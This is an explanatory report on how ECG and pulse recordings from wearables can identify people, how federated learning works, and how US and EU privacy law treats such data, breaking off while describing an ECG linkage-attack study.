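# Privacy of ECG and pulse data from wearables, and what federated learning does to protect it

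## What heart and pulse sensors record, and how federated learning works

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A photoplethysmogram (PPG) uses light to record blood volume in the skin. Hospitals have used both for decades, with PPG mainly in the finger clips that measure blood oxygen. Smartwatches, rings and adhesive chest patches now record the same signals in daily life, for anywhere from half a minute to weeks. Companies and researchers use the recordings to train models that detect irregular heart rhythms, estimate blood pressure or track sleep. *A Scoping Review of Deep Learning Methods for Photoplethysmography Data* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and later updated) counted 460 papers from 2017 to 2025 that applied deep learning to PPG. In 27 of them, the task was to recognise people by their pulse, since these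 signals can identify the person they came from.

Training such a model usually means copying everyone's recordings to one place. In federated learning, the recordings stay on the phones or in the hospitals that hold them. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the adjusted model to a central server, which combines the models it receives. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The adjusted models can still leak information about the recordings.

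### One heartbeat in two signals

A heartbeat begins with an electrical impulse that crosses the two upper chambers of the heart, the atria, and then the two lower ones, the ventricles, which pump blood to the lungs and the body. An ECG plots the resulting voltage on the skin against time. A small rounded bump, the P wave, marks the activation of the atria and normally lasts less than 0.12 seconds. A tall, narrow spike, the QRS complex, follows as the impulse spreads through the ventricles. It lasts about 0.06 to 0.10 seconds, and its highest point is the R peak. As the ventricles recover electrically, they produce a broad hump, the T wave, which lasts roughly 0.10 to 0.25 seconds. These durations come from Rathnayake, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Physiological Monitoring Applications of Wearable Multimodal Fusion Systems*. The time between consecutive R peaks, the RR interval, gives the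 heart rate. An interval of 0.8 seconds corresponds to 75 beats a minute.

A PPG sensor uses light to track changes in blood volume. A small lamp, usually green in a watch, shines into the skin, and a detector beside it measures how much light comes back. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the vessels, and the blood absorbs more light, so the reading dips. Software usually flips the curve so that a pulse looks like a rise. The flipped curve climbs to a systolic peak, then falls to a small dip (the dicrotic notch) about when the aortic valve closes. It often rises again to a lower diastolic peak, 0.1 to 0.3 seconds after the systolic one, as pressure waves return from arteries farther from the heart.

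The pulse reaches the wrist slightly after the R peak appears on the ECG because it takes time to travel from the heart. According to *Wearable Photoplethysmography for Cardiovascular Monitoring* (Charlton, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022), the heart and blood vessels both shape the pulse wave, its form changes with age and exercise, and physiologists do not yet fully understand how it arises. So a PPG records the timing of the beats and some information about the state of the arteries, but has no counterpart to the ECG's P wave.

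### Why a patch, a watch and a hospital machine give different signals

A digital sensor measures at fixed intervals, and its sampling rate, in hertz (Hz), is the number of measurements per second. Kind, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report in *Wearables for Telemonitoring in ATTR-Amyloidosis* that stationary medical ECG machines sample at 1,000 Hz and most wearable ones at 200 to 512 Hz, because wearables have to save battery and storage. PPG sensors can use lower rates, 21 to 64 Hz, because the pulse wave has no feature as sharp as the QRS spike.

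An ECG recording also depends on where the electrodes sit. An ECG "lead" is a voltage difference between points on the body, and a standard hospital ECG records twelve at once, each showing the heart from a different angle. Lead I is the left arm's voltage minus the right arm's, and lead II is the left leg's minus the right arm's. An Apple Watch has only two electrodes, one on its back and one on the dial at its side. *QTc measurement using Apple Watch electrocardiogram in congenital long QT syndrome* explains that touching the dial with the right index finger closes a circuit across both arms and records lead I for 30 seconds. Moving the watch to the left ankle gives lead II. A chest patch measures across a short stretch of skin near the heart, which doesn't exactly match any of the twelve leads.

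Manufacturers also filter the signal differently. The Zio chest patch keeps frequencies from 0.67 to 40 Hz, while the handheld KardiaMobile keeps those from 0.05 to 40 Hz, so the KardiaMobile preserves slow changes in the trace that the Zio removes.

Two recent datasets pair watch ECGs with recordings from hospital equipment or chest electrodes. *Paired clinical 12 lead and apple watch electrocardiogram data repository* (Akbilgic, Karabayir and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings from 243 adult survivors of childhood cancer, taken on a hospital machine while they lay down and, on average 42 minutes later, on an Apple Watch while they sat up. *HEART-Watch* (Kaetheeswaran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings from 40 healthy adults who wore a Google Pixel Watch and chest electrodes at the same time, both set up as lead I. In HEART-Watch, the average length of the QRS complex agreed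 to within 2 milliseconds. The watch overestimated the interval from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex by 10 milliseconds when people sat and 18 when they walked, probably because the P wave is faint at the wrist. A privacy test may therefore give different results on clean chest recordings and watch data, especially if it depends on the P wave.

| Device | Signal | Sampling rate | Length of recording | Source |
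|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital machine | ECG, 12 leads | 250 to 1,000 Hz | 10 seconds | Kind and colleagues; Akbilgic and colleagues |
| Apple Watch | ECG, 1 lead | 512 Hz | 30 seconds | Kind and colleagues |
| KardiaMobile | ECG, 1 lead | 300 Hz | 30 seconds | Kind and colleagues |
| Zio chest patch | ECG, 1 lead | 200 Hz | up to 14 days | Kind and colleagues |
| Google Pixel Watch | ECG and PPG | 250 Hz and 68 Hz | 4 minutes (in the study) | Kaetheeswaran and colleagues |

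PPG signals vary at least as much. Charlton and colleagues list the colour of the light, strap pressure, skin temperature and movement among the causes. They also note that the pulse wave differs in shape between the top of the wrist and the finger.

### Cutting recordings into windows

A Zio patch worn for two weeks records about 242 million measurements. Most models take much smaller inputs of a fixed size, so software cuts each recording into windows. These are often 30 seconds long, partly because smartwatches record ECGs of that length. Kaetheeswaran and colleagues cut their recordings this way and checked each window in two-second pieces for weak or broken signal. About 5% of the watch's ECG windows failed this check while people sat or stood, and 12.5% failed while they walked, but none of the watch's PPG windows failed.

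A window can also hold a single beat. *Privacy-preserving adaptive arrhythmia monitoring with wearable ECG* (Kartali, Koshtrevska and colleagues, 2026) describes Cardio-FL, an Android prototype that receives an ECG from a wearable sensor at 128 Hz, finds each R peak and keeps the 64 measurements around it, or half a second of signal. This includes the QRS complex and usually the P wave, but cuts off much of the T wave. Because a single beat doesn't show rhythm, the app adds four numbers that compare the RR intervals before and after the beat with the wearer's recent averages. At 75 beats a minute, one hour of usable signal yields 4,500 windows, so a training set with a million windows may come from very few people.

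### Where the recordings go

A wearable usually sends its readings to a phone over Bluetooth, and the phone's app often sends them to the maker's servers for storage and analysis. Among medical devices, a Holter monitor, a portable recorder that cardiologists give patients for one to three days, stores the ECG in its own memory until someone downloads it. Mobile cardiac telemetry sends the ECG to a remote monitoring centre while the patient goes about the day.

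Researchers often get less data than the device maker has. Most consumer devices give them only coarse output from proprietary algorithms, such as a heart rate (Hibbing and Khan, 2024, *Raw Photoplethysmography as an Enhancement for Research-Grade Wearable Activity Monitors*). Researchers who need the waveform find other ways to get it. Akbilgic and colleagues wrote their own phone app to extract Apple Watch recordings, converted the files and, with the participants' consent, posted them in a public repository with a spreadsheet of demographic data. The participants had had cancer as children, so anyone who identified a person from a recording would also learn that medical history.

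Kaetheeswaran and colleagues list thirteen smartwatch datasets, including their own. Five are open access, including one with four weeks of PPG from the daily lives of 49 people. Others require a signed data use agreement or a request to the researchers. Once people have copied a public dataset, nobody can take back the copies. Older hospital collections are also freely available, and most ECG models start from them. Two examples are PTB-XL, with 21,837 twelve-lead recordings from 18,885 patients, and MIT-BIH, with 48 half-hour recordings in which experts have labelled every beat.

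Cardio-FL ends this path at the phone. The ECG and PPG recordings stay there, and only part of a model goes to a server.

### Models, gradients and embeddings

A model here is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a window as input and outputs a prediction, such as "normal beat". The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on a set of examples. Training changes the weights to make the loss smaller.

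The gradient gives the direction of change. For each weight, it states how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises, so training moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With a weight of 3.0, a gradient of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2.0. A model with 5,000 weights has a gradient of 5,000 numbers, each of which depends on the recordings used to compute the loss.

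Many models for heart signals contain an encoder, which turns a window of the signal into a short list of numbers called an embedding. In Cardio-FL, the encoder reduces 68 numbers (64 for the shape of the beat and four for the rhythm) to an embedding of 16. A small classifier with 51 weights then uses the embedding to sort the beat into one of three types. Similar windows tend to get similar embeddings, so embeddings are convenient for comparing recordings, including to check whether two came from the same person.

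Cardio-FL also has a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the original 68 numbers from the 16. The decoder lets the phone train the model without labels, since people at home have no cardiologist to label their beats. The phone adds noise to a window, runs it through the encoder and decoder, and uses the squared difference between the result and the clean window as the loss. This training changes only the encoder and decoder, which hold 5,524 of the model's 5,575 weights. The classifier keeps the weights it had in the laboratory.

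### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, comes from McMahan and colleagues. A client is whoever holds data and trains locally, and the server coordinates. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server selects some of the clients and sends them the current shared weights.
2. Each client starts from those weights and trains on its own data, typically for several passes.
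3. Each client returns its update, meaning its new weights or the change from the old ones, along with the number of examples it used.
4. The server averages the results, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

The average gives more say to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

In this formula, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the weights from client $k$, $n_k$ for its number of training examples, and $n$ for the total over all clients in the round.

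For example, two clients might train a model with a single weight. One has 300 recordings and ends its local training at 2.0. The other has 100 recordings and ends at 4.0. The total is 400 recordings, so the new shared weight is 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 4.0 = 2.5. An unweighted average would have been 3.0. The result is the same if the clients send changes instead. If both started from 3.0, their changes are −1.0 and +1.0, the weighted average change is −0.5, and the new shared weight is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5.

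The server weights clients this way so that every recording counts equally, as it would in one pooled dataset. If each client takes one step using all its data, the server gets exactly the model weights that the same step on the pooled recordings would give. The weighting also gives someone who wears the sensor day and night more influence on the model than someone who wears it once a week.

In practice, clients take many steps per round because communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with one step per round. The result then only approximates pooled training, and averaging may not work, since the average of two good models can be a bad one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two models that read handwritten digits, each trained on a separate set of 600 examples. The average was poor when the models started from different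 random weights, but it beat both models when they started from the same weights. This is why every round begins by giving all clients the same weights.

Cardio-FL uses this algorithm with 20 rounds, three passes over the local data per round, and batches of 32 windows. A phone with 300 windows would take about 30 training steps before sending its weights to the server. To make testing easier, Kartali and colleagues also let a round run with a single client, in which case the "average" is that client's weights.

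### Federations of devices and federations of hospitals

Federated learning is called cross-device when the clients are personal devices and cross-silo when they are whole organisations. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) reports that cross-device systems can have up to millions of clients, while cross-silo systems usually have no more than a hundred.

Phones typically take part only while charging, idle and on wi-fi, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that a device drops out of a round when one of these conditions fails. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) explains that the server works with whichever devices are available and has little control over the selection. Hospitals have steadier connections, more computing power and far more data each than phones, and they can more easily connect directly to one another.

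For heart data, the most important difference is that a phone's update describes one person, while a hospital's may combine data from thousands of patients. The hospital still holds all their recordings, usually with names attached, and the patients have to trust it with them. Hospitals also tend to have doctors' diagnoses to train on, while phones mostly have unlabelled signal. Which arrangement applies does not depend on the type of sensor. If five research centres each store smartwatch recordings and train a model together, they form a cross-silo federation.

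## Deciding what must stay private, from whom, and under which law

A federated system can keep one thing private while exposing another. Encrypting the connection between phone and server stops an eavesdropper, but the server still reads every update. So before choosing a defence, the builder should write down what to protect, who might want it, what that person can see and what they already know. The builder might start with "Whoever runs the server must not find out whether a particular patient took part." The builder also has to decide whether to protect one recording or everything from one person. This choice matters most for differential privacy.

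### Four things that can leak

A person's identity is exposed when someone works out whose unnamed recording they have. For example, an employer with named ECGs from a fitness programme could match them to unnamed ECGs in a public research file and read the diagnoses stored with each match.

Attributes are facts such as age, sex or illness that a person hasn't disclosed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that many wearable makers share data with third parties for marketing or to influence insurance rates. An insurer that spotted an irregular rhythm in someone's pulse data could charge them more for a condition they had never reported.

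Participation means that a person's data helped to train the model. Revealing it may be harmless if the training set covers the general public, but not if everyone in the set has the same medical history. If someone trained a model on the Apple Watch recordings from survivors of childhood cancer, proof that a person was in the training set would also prove that the person had cancer as a child.

Finally, the signal itself leaks if someone reconstructs a recording from an update or a model. According to EFF, investigators have used heart rate and step data from wearables to work out where people were. Half a second of ECG wouldn't show where someone was, but it might be enough to match the recording to a person or infer an illness, and people can't change their heartbeat as they would a stolen password.

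### Who might exploit a leak, and what each one sees

| Adversary | What they see |
|---|---|
| Server operator | Each client's update, and the shared model before and after every round |
| Another client | The shared model in the rounds it joins, and its own data and update |
| Someone on the network | Updates and models if the connection lacks encryption, otherwise mainly the timing and size of messages |
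| User of the finished model | Its predictions, or all its weights if they can download it |
| Holder of leaked recordings | ECGs or PPGs with names attached, and any nameless ones that researchers have published |

Researchers often assume that the server is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but its operator tries to learn about clients from what it receives. In their survey of attacks, *The Federation Strikes Back* (2025), Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues note that the server can watch individual updates over time and also control which model the clients receive. A defence that works against a curious server may fail against a dishonest one whose operator sends out a doctored model. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit advises organisations to assess both risks.

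Other clients normally see only the combined model, but in a small federation that can be enough to work out a client's weights. In the earlier example of federated averaging, a client with 300 recordings finished training with a weight of 2.0, and the new shared weight was 2.5. If that client knows that the only other client had 100 recordings, it can solve 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × *x* = 2.5 to get the other client's weight, 4.0. This doesn't work with thousands of phones, but Zhao and colleagues say a typical round between hospitals has 5 to 10 clients, and a few of them could pool what they know.

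Attackers can also target the devices. *Federated Learning* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that an attacker could copy a local model while it is on the device, in transit or at the server. Phones and watches are hard to protect because their owners lack an organisation's expertise and resources.

An attacker who holds leaked recordings doesn't need access to the federated system. Help Net Security's *Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets* describes an attacker who compares public ECGs with recordings from wearables, telehealth services or leaked medical records. One party can also fill several roles. A watch maker that runs the server may already have recordings from the same customers under their names, so a test that assumes the server operator sees only model updates would understate the risk.

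### How to measure a leak

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing. A random guess among 109 people is right less than 1% of the time, so identifying them with 85% accuracy would be a serious leak. But if the question is whether each person took part in training, and 90% of the people in the test did not, always answering "no" is right 90% of the time, and an attack with 91% accuracy is barely better.

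Most attacks give each person a score, and the attacker answers "yes" for scores above a chosen threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen participant scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider, with ties counting as half. Suppose three participants score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three outsiders score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The participant scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

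Once the attacker has chosen a threshold, two rates describe the result:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{participants flagged}}{\text{all participants}} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{outsiders flagged}}{\text{all outsiders}}$$

To report the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR), the tester sets the threshold so that the attack flags only, say, 0.1% of outsiders, then measures the percentage of participants it flags. Random guessing would flag 0.1% of participants.

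This measure matters most when a false accusation has serious consequences. If an insurer screens 10,000 applicants, 100 of whom took part in a heart failure study, an attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% flags 60 participants and 990 outsiders, so about 94% of the accusations are false. With a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1%, it flags 10 participants and about 10 outsiders. The second setting finds fewer participants, but about half of the accusations are true, so the insurer might well act on them.

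AUC can hide this kind of attack. Suppose an attack recognises 10% of participants with certainty and can't tell the rest from outsiders. Its AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which looks close to harmless. A second attack that gives every participant a slightly raised score can have the same AUC. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first attack catches about 10% of participants, while the second catches about 0.2% if the scores follow a bell curve.

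Measuring a low false positive rate requires many people. With 1,000 outsiders, a rate of 0.1% is one false alarm. The HEART-Watch dataset has only 40 adults, so even if all of them served as outsiders, one false alarm would give a rate of 2.5%. Cutting their recordings into thousands of windows doesn't help, because windows from the same person resemble one another.

The builder can now turn the first draft of the threat into a testable requirement: "Someone who runs the server, follows the protocol and keeps every update must not be able to identify more than 1% of participants at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even with a named ECG from each person."

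### Nameless ECGs under US health privacy rules

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule binds health plans, health care providers that handle billing and similar transactions electronically, and the clearinghouses that process such transactions. It also binds contractors that handle patient data for them. A company that sells watches to consumers is normally none of these, so HIPAA usually does not protect the ECGs it holds, even though it can protect the same recordings in a hospital's files. The company would come under the rule if it handled recordings on a hospital's behalf, for example in a remote monitoring programme.

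A hospital can also take a recording out of the rule by de-identifying it. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two methods in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Under one of them, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, device serial numbers and the date of the ECG, except for the year. The list doesn't mention ECGs, but it includes "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints" and any other unique identifying characteristic, which HHS explains as anything that distinguishes an individual and allows for identification. A heartbeat could arguably fit that description, though researchers tend to assume that it doesn't. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025), for example, states that ECG data are not considered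 protected health information.

A hospital also can't use Safe Harbor if it has "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. Knowing about published re-identification studies isn't enough, but a hospital does have actual knowledge if it's told that the recipient has an algorithm that can identify the patients, unless it later learns otherwise. So a hospital can probably publish nameless ECGs under Safe Harbor even if its staff have read the research on matching heartbeats, but it can't give them to a company that it knows can do the matching.

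Under the other method, Expert Determination, a qualified expert must find and document that the risk of identification is "very small", given the other information the expected recipient could reasonably obtain. HHS sets no numerical limit. Some experts put an end date on their certificates because technology and available data change. For ECGs, this method seems to reflect the actual risk better because the expert has to consider the waveform as well as the labels attached to it.

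### Health data, updates and trained models under the GDPR

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are personal if they relate to someone whom the holder or another person could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. Data with names replaced by codes are still personal as long as identification remains possible. The GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove, so a file that meets the Safe Harbor standard in the US may still be personal data in Europe.

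Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data, or biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An ECG that a watch uses to look for irregular rhythms is health data, and one that it uses to unlock a phone is also biometric data. Wearables also mix sensitive readings with ordinary ones. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that if a company collects both together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set.

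Keeping recordings on the phone does not remove these legal requirements, because training there is also processing and needs a legal basis. The EDPS also warns against assuming that updates or the resulting models are anonymous. It considers reconstructing data from updates difficult and perhaps impossible in most cases, but wants the organisation responsible for the data to assess the risk for each system at the outset.

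The main guidance on finished models is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wrote at the Irish data protection authority's request. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about the people in the training set from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data by querying it, even by accident. This must hold for every person in the training set, so a low average such as an AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that a model is anonymous. The 10% of participants in the earlier example would be enough to show that the model isn't anonymous.

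The opinion lists attacks that a developer might test, including attribute inference, membership inference and reconstruction. Passing these tests is evidence that the model resists those attacks, but not others. Authorities may expect more of a public model than of one that only employees can use. They should also look at what someone with direct access to the model could extract, so restricting its outputs may not be enough. Ideally, they will check the threat model behind the protections, the ratio of training data to weights, and who ran which tests and when. A developer who can't back up a claim of anonymity may be found to have broken the GDPR's accountability rule.

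If a model really is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to operating it, even if the training was unlawful. The GDPR still applies to the new heart recordings that users feed into the model. The opinion does not analyse Article 9, so the developer of a heart model has to work out separately which of that article's exceptions allows the training.

### Washington State's law for consumer health data

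Some US states have filled part of the gap that HIPAA leaves. The My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers anyone who lives in Washington State or whose health data a company collects there. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* defines health data to include vital signs, bodily functions and measurements of either. The definition also includes biometric data, which come from measuring a person's body or behaviour and identify that person, alone or combined with other data. Unlike under the GDPR, this applies whether or not the purpose was to identify someone. An ECG or PPG that can identify the wearer seems to meet this definition, although neither is listed among the examples.

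Under the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.373 RCW* (2023), a company needs consent to collect ECG and pulse data from wearables, unless it needs the data to provide something the customer asked for. Sharing the data requires separate consent, with the same exception, and selling it requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. "Collect" includes inferring, deriving or otherwise processing data in any manner, so federated training on a customer's phone may count as collection even though the recordings never leave the phone. Customers can have their data deleted, including from backups, but the deletion rules don't mention models already trained on the data.

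Data counts as deidentified only if no one can reasonably use it to infer information about an identifiable consumer or link it to that person or their device. The company must also publicly promise not to re-identify the data and bind recipients by contract. The Act exempts information that HIPAA protects, health care data de-identified under HIPAA's standard, and research that meets certain conditions, such as oversight by an ethics board. Most hospital federations will therefore be exempt, but the Act will usually apply to a federation run by a watch maker.

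Individuals can sue under Washington's My Health My Data Act. Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) reports that a Washington resident filed the first case on February 10, 2025, against Amazon, over location data from phone apps. Benesch's *Emerging Enforcement Trends in Digital Health Data Privacy* (2026) notes that Nevada has adopted a similar law and that Connecticut has borrowed parts of it. Federal regulators can also act against companies that HIPAA doesn't cover if they break their privacy promises. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and two states sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that it had promised to keep health information private and then shared it with advertisers. A watch maker that advertises its federated training as "private" should be able to explain what it means by the word.

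### Should an ECG count as biometric data?

Ziyu Wang, who co-authored the re-identification study that Help Net Security describes, wants regulators to reclassify ECGs as biometric data and protect them more strictly than ordinary clinical data. Before sharing ECGs, institutions would have to estimate the risk of re-identification, even for files without names, and mention that risk when asking patients for consent. Researchers would work under controlled access with audits instead of exchanging raw files, and institutions would remove or blur exact timestamps and device identifiers. Wang argues that the identifying patterns are part of the heartbeat, so removing them all would damage the medical content. Wang sees a similar risk of re-identification in PPG.

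This would matter less in the EU, where an identifiable ECG already has special protection as health data, than under HIPAA. If ECGs were added to HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of identifiers, hospitals could no longer use Safe Harbor to publish them.

Hallaj and colleagues argue for open research data. Widespread sharing of genomic data sped up cancer research, and rapid sharing helped scientists understand COVID-19. Controlled access causes delays, can exclude people without a trusted institution behind them, and depends on a committee that may stop doing its work. They also distinguish identifying the person behind a recording from merely finding that the recording is unique, which they call "pseudo-reidentification". The ECG studies they reviewed used public databases without names, so an attacker would still need to link a recording to a name. They consider re-identification by outsiders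 unlikely, though not impossible.

That last argument depends on how hard it is to find a named recording of the same person. If only the original researchers had one, open sharing would be fairly safe. But an attacker can use a recording from the person's watch instead of the researchers' list of names. As companies store more named heart data, the argument gets weaker and the case for Wang's controls on raw ECGs gets stronger.

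### What wearable makers do with the data they hold

EFF's July 2026 review, *Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports*, gives some idea of who can access those recordings. Klosowski (2026) read the public policies of ten makers (Amazfit, Apple, Coros, Garmin, Google (including Fitbit), Hume, Oura, Polar, Suunto and Whoop) and emailed each company to confirm the findings. The review covers what the companies promise, and Klosowski did not test the devices.

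Only Apple offers end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading health data in its cloud. It is on by default, but it protects only data in Apple's Health app. Once a user shares data with another service, such as Strava, that service can probably read it. Most of the other makers encrypt data on the way to their servers and in storage but hold the keys, so they and anyone they give access to can read the data.

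Police and other authorities can demand data from wearables with a subpoena or a warrant. Only Apple and Google publish reports on how often governments ask for it. Apple, Google and Whoop promise to notify users of requests, and Oura made the same promise in June 2026. Suunto told EFF that it might publish reports in future. Klosowski found no public policy from the other five makers on publishing reports or notifying users, and none of them replied.

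Some Garmin and Polar watches work without sending anything to the cloud, though certain models then lose features. Apple Watch owners can switch off cloud syncing and keep their health data on the phone.

Federated learning doesn't protect users from a maker that already keeps readable copies of their heart recordings in its cloud. It helps more when the maker can't read the recordings. EFF acknowledges that end-to-end encryption makes AI features harder to build, because they would typically have to run on the watch or phone, where federated training takes place.

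## Testing whether an ECG or pulse signal identifies its owner

A company can use named heart recordings to identify an unnamed one only if recordings from the same person resemble each other more than recordings from different people. A developer can test this before training any model. The result also shows how serious it would be if someone later reconstructed part of a signal from a model update.

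### Why heartbeats differ between people

The electrical impulse takes a slightly different path through every heart. The heart's size, its position in the chest and the tissue around it also affect the voltage on the skin. None of this changes much from one beat to the next, so a person's QRS complexes look alike. The time between beats varies far more because the nervous system speeds the heart up and slows it down all day, so heart rate alone is a poor guide to identity.

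According to *REAN* (Ki, Park and colleagues, 2026), the shape of the QRS complex carries most of the identifying information, while diagnosing irregular rhythms depends more on timing and on the P and T waves. In *TransECG*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise 87 people, which it did with 88.6% accuracy. The parts of the ECG it weighted most included the R peak, the QRS complex and the stretch between the P wave and the QRS complex. The paper also states that nobody appeared in both the training and the test data, but that can't be true of the 88.6% result, because such a network can only name people it was trained on.

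If the QRS complex is the most useful part of an ECG for identifying someone, a watch gives an attacker much of the identifying information that a hospital machine does, because the watch in HEART-Watch measured QRS duration almost as accurately as chest electrodes did.

*Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a PPG reading as a mixture of a signal from the heart, arteries and skin, which differs between people, and noise from movement, stray light and the band shifting on the wrist. The two interact, so software can't simply subtract the noise to recover a clean pulse.

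### How to run the test

1. Enrol people by collecting at least one named recording from each. Tang and colleagues used six seconds of PPG per person.
2. Filter all recordings, convert them to the same sampling rate and cut them into windows of equal length.
3. Turn each window into features. These can be measurements, such as the length of the QRS complex, or an embedding from an encoder.
4. Compare each nameless window with every enrolled person and find the closest match.
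5. Accept the match only if it is closer than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, label the window as a stranger's.
6. Count the errors separately for enrolled people and for strangers.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers. Anna's is (1.0, 2.0), Ben's is (3.0, 1.0), and the threshold is a distance of 0.5. An unlabeled window at (1.2, 2.1) is 0.22 from Anna and 2.11 from Ben, so the system names Anna. Another window, at (2.0, 3.5), is also closest to Anna, but its distance of 1.80 is above the threshold, so the system reports a stranger. Without the threshold, it would have named Anna for this window too.

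Some researchers instead train a classifier with one output for each enrolled person and use its highest probability as the measure of closeness. This often works well, but they have to retrain the classifier whenever they enrol someone new, whereas an encoder can compare people who weren't in its training data.

In biometrics, the false acceptance rate is the share of strangers that a system accepts, which the previous section called the false positive rate. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine matches that the system rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. A system can also accept an enrolled person under the wrong name, and neither rate necessarily includes that error.

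### Strangers and later recordings

In a closed test, the owner of the unnamed recording is always among the candidates, so the system only has to pick the closest match. In an open test, the owner may be missing. A system can score 100% on a closed test and still wrongly match every recording whose owner is not a candidate. Someone who knows that a colleague took part in a small study, and has named recordings from everyone in it, faces a closed problem. An employer searching a public file of 10,000 ECGs for its 200 employees faces an open one.

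The time between recordings also affects the results. Researchers often cut one recording into two parts, enrol people with one and test on the other. The electrodes, posture and background noise are then almost the same in both parts, so the system may partly be recognising the recording session rather than the person. An attacker with data from someone's watch would usually have to match it to a recording from another day and another device.

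The 48 recordings in the MIT-BIH dataset come from 47 people, so nearly everyone has only one. Any identification test that uses only MIT-BIH therefore mostly matches parts of the same recording to each other.

To make the test realistic, the builder should enrol people on one day and test them weeks later, on a different device if the attacker would have one. The builder should also include many people who never enrolled, and count errors by person as well as by signal window.

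### What ECG studies have found

The idea of identifying people by their ECG goes back at least to 2001, when Biel, Pettersson and colleagues published *ECG Analysis: A New Approach in Human Identification*. *Does de-identification of data from wearable Biometric Monitoring Technologies...* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 72 studies that had identified people with wearable sensors. Of the 57 that reported the share of correct identifications, all but four reached 86% to 100%. Only about half of the studies reported how much signal they needed, and the amounts ranged from 1 to 300 seconds.

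These figures cover 20 kinds of sensor, including brainwave headsets and motion sensors. Only eight of the studies used ECGs, with 5 to 33 people each, and four used PPG. In the largest ECG study, 33 people wore clothing with a built-in sensor for six weeks of ordinary life, and ten heartbeats were enough to identify them with 96% accuracy. Another study identified five firefighters almost perfectly from single heartbeats recorded up to six months after the training data. This suggests an ECG can stay recognisable for months, but with only five people, a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

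All the studies in the review had a complete list of participants. Most collected their data in one session or in sessions close together, so Chikwetu and colleagues couldn't say how quickly identification gets worse over time.

People can be identified even in larger groups. The review cites a study that used twelve-lead ECGs and other health records from 40,000 patients and correctly identified 94.6% of them. The rate fell to 78.5% for patients with premature ventricular contractions, which are extra beats that start in the ventricles and have an unusual shape.

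Aguelal and Palmieri (2025), in *Ecg de-anonymization*, designed an attack that matches anonymous ECGs to known people. It combines features from a neural network with features specific to ECGs, and they tested it on three public datasets. On MIT-BIH, it was right 97.2% of the time on average, compared with 81.9% for the best earlier attack. Almost everyone in MIT-BIH has only one recording, so this result mainly shows that the attack can match parts of the same recording. They report consistent results on ECG-ID and MIMIC-IV, which allow a stricter test because both include people with several recordings.

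### A linkage attack that allows for strangers

The study that Help Net Security described is *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025). In the study, the attacker has ECGs labeled with the names of some people but doesn't know which of those people, if any, appear in a collection of ECGs without names.

The researchers merged five public datasets and reported a total of 109 people, although their table of datasets adds up to 106. The participants include people with irregular heart rhythms, people with heart failure and members of the general population. The researchers converted the recordings to 250 Hz, cut them into eight-second windows and trained a vision transformer, a type of neural network that divides its input into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. Each patch covered 0.08 seconds of ECG.

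The network gives a probability for each known person. If the highest probability is below the threshold, the attacker labels the window "unknown". The test set included both known people and people whose data was not in the training set.

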